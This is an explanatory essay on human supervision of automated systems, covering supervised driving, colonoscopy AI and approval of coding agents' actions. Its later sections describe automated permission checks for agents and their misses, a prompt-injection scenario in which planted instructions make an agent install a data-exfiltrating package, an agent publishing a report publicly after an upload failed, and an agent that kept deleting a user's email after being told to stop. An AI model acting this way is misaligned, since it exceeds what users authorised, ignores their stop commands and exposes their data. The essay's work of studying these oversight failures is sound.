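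Under the invoice rule, a check is worth most where errors are most common, but the tasks with the most errors aren't necessarily good ones to delegate. In Azevedo's model, the largest share of reviewed work should go to tasks the machine gets right about 75% of the time. Reviewers find little to correct when the machine is much more accurate than that, and they have to redo most of the work when it is much less accurate.

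The tests of this theory are weak. Azevedo ran them on simulations built from the theory's own assumptions and on a partly reconstructed software workflow. The simulated reviewers always catch the same share of errors, although participants in the study by Foroughi and colleagues did worse under a high workload. But the argument about masking doesn't depend on those simulations, because it follows from simple arithmetic whenever someone corrects errors and the record shows only the result.

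### How many machines one person can supervise

If each machine needs attention only now and then, one person can supervise several. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and on the interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it working well again:

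fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a robot can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 14/2 = 7. After helping one robot, the supervisor spends 12 minutes on the other six and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

This schedule works only if the robots never have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied operators of unmanned aircraft and added waiting time to the formula:

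fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Noticing can take seconds or minutes. If the robots in the example wait 2 minutes on average, the fan-out drops from 7 to 12/4 + 1 = 4. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, including waiting time reduced the predicted number of aircraft by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from operators not noticing problems. More automation only partly solved this. The predicted number still fell by 36% under management by exception, where the automation proceeds unless the operator steps in, even though there should be few queues.

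Neglect time also depends on the supervisor. Olsen and Goodrich observed that people who don't trust a robot intervene much sooner. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots one person could supervise, and the error grew with the gap between the person's estimate and the robot's real ability. In the example, a supervisor who returns to each robot after 6 minutes instead of 12 can handle only 6/2 + 1 = 4 robots. One who thinks the robots can work alone for 20 minutes will leave each one waiting for 8 minutes.

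Silent failures mean that the formula overestimates even further how many robots one person can supervise. With seven robots, the supervisor spends all 14 minutes of every cycle on robots that need help, and has no time to check those that seem fine. Suppose each robot also needs one minute of checking per cycle while it works. Each robot then takes 3 minutes of the supervisor's time per cycle, so one person can supervise at most four. Four robots would keep the supervisor busy 86% of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below 70%, the supervisor can take on only three.

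The neglect time may also be wrong. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot driving into a dead end can approach its target quickly, so it appears effective while its remaining route gets longer. If engineers measure neglect time by speed and a robot is carrying blood samples to a ward that has moved, they will count those minutes as time it can safely work alone.

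## Staying able to notice a failure in a machine that seldom fails

A check does no good if the supervisor sees a failure without recognising it, or recognises it but can't deal with it. Both problems become more likely as the machine improves. The classic explanation is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with the operators of industrial plants.

Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify. Operators do the rest and must take over when something goes wrong. They therefore rarely work the controls except in the hardest situations, and they no longer get practice from routine work.

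An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner and struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

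An operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over within seconds doesn't have time to do that.

Monitoring is hard even for someone who never has to take over. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings is a poor safeguard, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That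 may be enough to catch a blind spot, since a person can see that a robot's route leads through a glass door without recomputing the route.

A more reliable machine can still be the better choice even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 1,000 runs, and its supervisor, kept alert by frequent errors, catches nine of them. A new version makes one error in 1,000 runs, but the supervisor now catches only a third of errors. Uncaught errors fall from 1 to about 0.67 per 1,000 runs, so a tenfold improvement in the machine prevents only a third of the accidents. A manager who assumed the supervisor would still catch nine in ten errors would expect 0.1 uncaught errors per 1,000 runs.

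### Where the attention goes

Psychologists describe two effects of working with reliable automation, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is monitoring a machine less than the situation calls for because it has been reliable. Automation bias is using the machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. It leads people to miss a problem because no alert sounded, or to follow wrong advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

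In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both problems and concluded that attention plays a central part in each. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Experts are prone to it too, and practice alone doesn't cure it. Even a supervisor who checks at the optimal rate can be complacent if they look without taking in what is there.

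Few experiments use automation that almost never fails, because each participant then provides very little data. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made just two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm.

Trust fell among the people who detected the failures and rose among those who didn't. An overlooked error looks like another success, so the supervisors with the most reason to become warier became more confident. They would presumably have been even less likely to catch the next error.

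### Drivers who saw the obstacle

Inattention is an obvious explanation for such misses, and making people look is an obvious remedy. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested how well this remedy works in a series of experiments for the carmaker Volvo, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up in detail and analyses what the drivers did.

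Seventy-six people each spent half an hour on a test track near Gothenburg in a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, following another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat was imitating the automation. The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and to steer or brake whenever necessary. Sixteen participants got written instructions and 60 got classroom training. The researchers' examples of what the car could not handle included objects in the lane. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a message to watch the road. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder after five seconds with their hands off the wheel and a sound after ten.

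At the end of the drive, a garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car stood in the lane. Participants could first see it from about 200 metres away, 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then hid the object until it swerved out of the lane, leaving participants about 60 metres and three seconds to react. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object, even though the reminders had kept people's eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. All but one participant looked at the road throughout the last two seconds. Holding the wheel made no difference either, as nine of the 30 drivers required to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

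Pipkorn and colleagues used the videos to work out when each driver first showed surprise, touched the wheel and started to steer. Every driver who avoided the object was steering at least a second before reaching it. Only about half of those who crashed steered at all, and a third never touched the wheel.

After the drive, participants rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the object. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. Both groups had shown surprise about 7.5 seconds before the object. But the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.1 seconds for the typical high-trust driver, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h.

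So the drivers who crashed had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it, and 95% of them said so afterwards. For half an hour, leaving things to the car had been the right decision every time. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver continually predicts how fast an object ahead will grow in their view, and acts when it grows faster than predicted. A driver who expects the car to brake or swerve will let the object grow larger before acting.

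The trust ratings are the weakest part of this evidence, because the drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just driven into a garbage bag while waiting for the car to avoid it may well conclude that they must have trusted the car, so the researchers treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. More than half of the high-trust drivers (25 of 46) still avoided the object, and they steered at about the same time as the low-trust drivers. Earlier inattention may partly explain why some drivers crashed. About 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, though they were looking at it by the end.

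The Volvo result is compatible with the 1993 experiment, in which people with a high score for complacency caught more failures. The 1993 questionnaire measured a general readiness to trust automation, whereas the Volvo drivers rated their trust in one car to handle one object. Someone who readily trusts automation can still know that a particular car won't stop for a garbage bag.

This complicates the case for relying on the supervisor's private information. The drivers could see the bag but did not realize that the car would not respond to it. A hospital supervisor who sees the robot approach a glass partition is in the same position if they assume that the robot has detected the glass.

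### Slower reactions to expected hazards

Late reactions have causes other than false expectations. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive through a simulated town at 30 miles per hour, both by hand and with Level 2 automation, which steers and maintains speed while the driver supervises. The researchers told participants that the system could not detect any hazards, and they included a real or potential hazard about every minute.

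Participants first looked at the real hazards about equally early in both conditions, but they acted later when the automation was on. These are the average times of their first braking or steering, measured from the moment when the hazard became real:

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Supervising, hands off |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
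| Oncoming car turning across the lane | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

The delay was between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds, and a car at this speed covers about 13 metres in a second. With the automation on, participants were also less likely to slow down or steer away when pedestrians walked towards the road but stopped short of it.

The experiment gave participants no reason to think the car would brake for a pedestrian, and hazards came too often to be surprising. One likely cause of the supervisors' slower responses is that a person who is steering is already using their hands and feet, so a small correction is easy, while a supervisor first has to decide to intervene. The instructions may also have contributed, because the researchers had asked participants to keep the automation on as much as possible. Either way, a supervisor who sees a hazard as early as a driver may still need more time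 to respond, and any plan that relies on supervisors to step in has to allow for that time.

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which 32 drivers had too little time to take over when their car's automation reached its limit in a bend. All 32 crossed into the oncoming lane. Getting their hands back on the wheel added a stage to their reaction that someone steering by hand doesn't have.

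### Two trucks in Florida

In May 2016, a truck turned across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla that was using Autopilot, the company's supervised driving system. The car drove under the trailer, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2017 that Autopilot did not identify the truck and that Tesla had not designed it to identify trucks crossing the car's path. A person looking at the road could have seen the truck in time, but the Tesla's driver took no action. During the 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip when Autopilot was on, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

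A second driver died in much the same way at Delray Beach in March 2019. According to the NTSB's report, the driver had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for most of that time. Neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved. The lapse began within seconds of the driver switching the system on, too soon for a long, dull stretch of supervising to have caused it. Habits formed on earlier drives seem a likelier cause, though the evidence is not enough to be certain.

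In both cases, the NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to over-reliance on the automation. It also criticised Tesla for a design that let drivers disengage for long periods. Each crash required Autopilot to miss the truck while the driver was inattentive. These two failures are not independent, because drivers look away more when the machine has been doing well, and Autopilot could do well for a long time before it met a crossing truck. Multiplying their separate probabilities therefore can't establish that such crashes are extremely rare.

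The NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict these systems to the conditions they are designed for and find better ways to tell whether a driver is engaged. The NTSB cannot make rules. NHTSA can, but it has dealt with supervised driving systems mainly after the fact, through crash reports, defect investigations and recalls. Since 2021, it has required manufacturers to report certain crashes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US to strengthen Autopilot's checks on the driver, and the following April NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the changes were sufficient. In 2026, NHTSA moved its investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility to an engineering analysis. Supervision therefore still depends largely on the driver, and on whatever checks the manufacturer chooses to build in.

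Pipkorn and colleagues noted in 2021 that most US states did not specifically prohibit hands-off driving, while European rules required a visual warning after 15 seconds with hands off the wheel and an audible one after 30. Their results suggest that requiring drivers to hold the wheel would not have prevented the crashes on the test track, though they think it could help with other failures, such as the car suddenly steering the wrong way.

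### Does the skill itself fade?

A supervisor may notice a failure in time and still lack the skill to take over. Bainbridge's argument implies that this will happen, but direct evidence from work with AI is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study that measured their performance without AI after they had got used to it.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, and AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such software. The researchers told The Hospitalist that each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

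Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other explanations are possible, such as differences in the patients or the season, because nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to searching less thoroughly, and carried that habit over to examinations without AI.

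A more recent trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

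| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but the three who had found polyps least often at the start did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The remaining gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. They found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases.

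The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Detection may decline after doctors get used to AI, but apparently not always, and nobody yet knows what determines whether it does.

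### Comparing the remedies

Reminders to pay attention are easy to provide and keep drivers' eyes on the road, but the Volvo crashes show that looking ahead isn't enough if drivers don't realise the car won't respond to what they see. Drivers' responses to reminders may be more useful than the reminders themselves. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed 54 drivers from the same experiments and found three warning signs in the half hour before the obstacle: looking at the road too little, staring fixedly at its centre, and reacting slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined these signs was very good at predicting who would crash. A car with an eye tracker could run the algorithm during the drive and switch off some of its assistance when the driver seemed disengaged, but the algorithm would first have to work on drivers outside the study.

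Explaining the machine's limits in advance has not worked well. All of the Volvo participants had received such an explanation. In the simulator study with the bend, the researchers also had the car brake hard for no reason, and told 16 of the 32 drivers about the system as a car manual would. Only seven drivers overrode the braking with the accelerator, so at least nine of the 16 who had been told about the system failed to do so.

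In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) described a car's steering assistance to 96 drivers as either more or less capable, regardless of how capable it really was. On public roads, drivers who had heard it described as more capable took their hands off the wheel more often, whichever version of the system they were driving. But later, on a test track, when the car drifted out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle, the description made no difference to how fast they reacted.

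Experiencing the failure had a clearer effect. Afterward, drivers in all groups kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more of the time, even when the researchers asked them to text or watch a video. Their stated trust did not change significantly, which is another reason to judge supervisors by what they do. The researchers measured this within a single session of about four hours, so the effect might wear off after a month of uneventful driving.

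This suggests that training should let people experience the failures they will have to catch. For the hospital robot, that could mean taking each new supervisor to the glass partition, letting the robot drive towards it, and having them press the stop button. They would learn that the robot looks the same just before it fails as it does when it is working normally. This practice belongs in a simulator or a planned exercise, because Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a machine that is made to fail more often in everyday work. Practice also can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies for those. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

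Laboratory experiments support periods of manual work. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, it is well established that handing a task back to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. Bainbridge also suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift to maintain skill. The Polish data give some reason to doubt that this is enough to maintain skill. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations, nearly half, without it, yet their detection rate was lower. If AI did cause the drop, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. What people practise probably matters too. A porter who takes over the robot's runs past the glass partition gets relevant practice and keeps the robot away from its blind spot, but would learn little about its failures from taking over its easiest corridor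 once a week.

The remaining option is to depend less on the supervisor. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver, or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and the car only assists. In one design of the second kind, the person drives and the computer takes control only when an eye tracker shows that they are distracted. Nobody has to watch a machine that hardly ever fails, but a computer that can't detect a crossing truck still won't detect it during the two seconds it is in control.

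Bainbridge sees no real alternative to an automatic response when a machine can fail very quickly. If engineers can't provide a reliable one and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The machine should shut itself down if stopping is cheap and safe. Bainbridge also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control.

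An automatic safeguard can help with a machine's blind spot only if the safeguard doesn't have the same blind spot. Tesla's check for degraded cameras failed along with the cameras. A hospital robot that moves at walking pace can have a bumper that cuts the power on contact, which works even if the lidar missed the glass and nobody was watching. A car at 70 km/h can't rely on contact to detect obstacles, so it needs a different kind of sensor, or a driver who knows the car won't stop.

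## Approving the actions of software agents

A car at 70 km/h gives its driver a few seconds to step in, but a software agent can wait before each step for as long as its supervisor likes. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands on a computer. Suppose a developer asks one to delete old test results from a shared folder. A colleague still needs some of those results for a report, which the developer knows and the agent doesn't. The developer can supervise the agent in three ways:

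| Way of supervising | When the developer decides | What they have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Before every command | The text of one command |
| Approving a plan | Once, before the work starts | The agent's description of what it will do |
| Standing ready to interrupt | At any time during the work | Whatever they happen to be watching |

Only approving each action gives the developer a chance to stop every harmful command before it runs. An approved plan may leave out the command that does the damage, and a developer ready to interrupt may notice a deletion only after the files are gone. Approving each action should therefore be the safest method, provided that people read what they approve.

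### Approving each action

Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (spring 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

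A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve commands carelessly, because if 5 commands in 1,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.5% of them. What people do to avoid permission prompts is better evidence. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

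In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others, so more warnings seem unlikely to solve the problem.

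The prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In the shared folder, a command that deletes everything older than 90 days does not show that some of the files belong to a colleague.

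### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people would catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered, and they worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

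The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that judges actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

Part of that decline may be due to differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue during the session can't be the main problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may never have expected to be needed, like the Volvo drivers who looked at the obstacle and relied on the car to avoid it.

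### What a human adds to the check

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Reviewing every command by hand therefore added about half a percentage point.

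Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, or about 5%. They caught nearly 15% of the commands that the check also blocked, so they did worst where a backstop is needed. If the two kinds of miss had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. A command that looks harmless to the check may also look harmless to a person reading the same text. Because six is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%, but even a person who caught 11% would be a poor backstop.

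Human supervisors might do even worse in everyday use. People tend to miss rare failures, and a supervisor who sees only the commands that the check has let through would see dangerous ones about a ninth as often as the testers would without the check.

The result applies to a person who knows little beyond the text of the command. The testers were working on someone else's project, so they had little private information about it. A developer who knows about the colleague's report could refuse a deletion that passes the check and looks fine to any stranger. The study can't show how often real developers do that.

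The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits commercially when agents run for longer without interruption. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have approved actions more freely than they would at work. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the check. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

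In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant approval requests, but points to the 11% it missed and wants more independent confirmation. He worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. For example, instructions for running a test suite might tell the agent to install a package that secretly copies out all the data it can reach. He doesn't see how any version of the check could stop that, and would rather run agents without access to anything they could damage or leak.

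Another experiment suggests that people can do much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. It proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The prompts were few and plainly worded, and more than a third called for a refusal under the study's rules. Some of the seven actions were fairly welcome, since 88% of this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

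A second group decided on only ten actions, because a model had already allowed the other eight. The ten included all seven excessive actions, and this group blocked 53.9% of the excessive ones, so cutting the prompts by almost half did not help people catch more. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action and blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Their options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about excessive actions, they approved two thirds of them. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well they were protected.

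### Limits that nobody told the agent

The automated check can also miss actions that the user never agreed to. Anthropic designed it to read the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards approval, or the output of earlier commands, which might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, it approved 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the same check on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed far more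 than in Anthropic's own tests.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain many such misses in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran three coding agents, each with its own automated check, and recorded 143 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Of these, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The user meant only their own files but hadn't said so, and the check approved deleting someone else's.

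The researchers then stated the limits in each request and had the checks judge the same actions again. The checks now approved between 8% and 26% of the unauthorised actions, depending on the product, down from between 67% and 92%. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Using a stronger model did not consistently improve the results. When the agents redid the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

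In the shared folder example, then, the developer's knowledge is most useful at the start. If they write "keep anything that belongs to a colleague" in the request, the agent can follow it and the check can enforce it. Otherwise, the developer has to spot the problem in one command among dozens. Real developers will do less well than the researchers, who took the limits from the benchmark's answer key and so never left one out. The benchmark also used deliberately vague requests, which may make missing limits look more common than they are in ordinary work.

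### Approving a plan

Many coding agents can write a plan and wait for approval before they start. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve an action. This suggests that people think harder about plans, though it doesn't show that they catch more dangers. A plan contains many decisions, and someone may reject it because they prefer a different design. To compare plan reviews and action approvals fairly, researchers would have to put a harmful step into some plans and count how many people noticed.

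Approving a plan should still work better than approving individual commands. Suppose the cleanup takes 60 commands and the developer has five minutes to supervise it. They can spend five seconds on each command, or all five minutes on a plan to "delete all results older than 90 days". The plan is closer to how the developer thinks about the results, so it is much more likely to remind them of the colleague's report.

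Developers already put much of their effort into planning to reduce the supervision needed later, as *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes. They list what the agent should not do as well as its goals, and some have several agents draft plans, because disagreements between them can expose a weak assumption. *Waypoint* (2026) presents a planning tool that shows the agent's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria (the conditions that the finished work must meet) before the developer authorises anything. The developer can then easily correct an assumption such as "nobody needs results older than 90 days".

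The weakness of plan approval is that the agent may depart from the approved plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that developers treat the plan as a faithful account of how the agent worked. When developers review the result, they check the plan because it is easier than checking the code.

A developer who approves an agent's plan may not foresee what the agent will do if the plan fails. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Any developer would have approved the upload, and nobody would have thought to list the fallback. An automated check blocked the publication. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends limits that stay in place when the agent changes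 its plan.

### Letting the agent run

Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

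The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. These questions can draw out private information, but only when the agent recognises that something is missing. It has no reason, for example, to ask about a colleague's report it has never heard of.

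Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when it matters. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. Most of those turns may need no correction, so the lack of intervention isn't necessarily neglect.

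Interruptions could also rise without any improvement in supervision. Users who approve every action can reject one at the prompt, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they switch the prompts off, they have to interrupt to make the same objections. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. And people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to stay.

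Only some interruptions are corrections. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while in 17% they stepped in because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they interrupted to supply context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

Other data suggest that most correction happens after the agent has finished. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns but pushed back in another 45.7%, often to correct the agent or report a failure. (They also found that agents rarely stop to ask. Anthropic's finding was that its agent asks more often than users interrupt, which is also rare.)

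Late correction is fine for code that nobody has used yet, but it can't bring back a deleted database. In a sample of actions by its business customers' agents, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions overnight would take about four that nobody could undo.

A supervisor who is ready to interrupt an agent also needs it to stop when told to. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

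The usage study shows that experienced users approve less and interrupt more, but it doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. The quiz players who could mute their AI teammates mostly did so too late. Users probably lose little protection when an automated check replaces action prompts, because people catch so little at the prompts. If nothing replaces the prompts, users have less oversight than before, however often they interrupt.

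### Do agents wear down their supervisors?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies design agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging a fast stream of commands, plans and explanations, so they tire and approve without reading. Over months, they also do less of the work themselves and lose the skill to judge it, which is Bainbridge's irony applied to agents.

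Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that the damage compounds. Companies use approvals to evaluate and train their agents, so if tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next review even easier to skim. The evidence for the rest of their argument is uneven. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but the colonoscopy studies disagree about whether skill fades over months.

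Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the workplace. Software could ask supervisors to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to name the assumption their approval depends on. It could also batch related actions for review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and make sure reviewers don't personally gain from approving. They could also plant known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

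One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people rarely read explanations closely, and that an explanation can make people trust a wrong action more.

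A more practical reply is that people are better suited to fewer, larger decisions. An extra question at every prompt would tire them further. Anthropic warns against requiring a human to approve every action, because such rules create friction without necessarily making anything safer. The high rejection rate for plans is also consistent with giving people fewer, larger decisions, as is the batch review that Mitchell and colleagues propose. The two sides differ more over the small decisions. Anthropic hands these to an automated check, while Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to keep people capable of making them.

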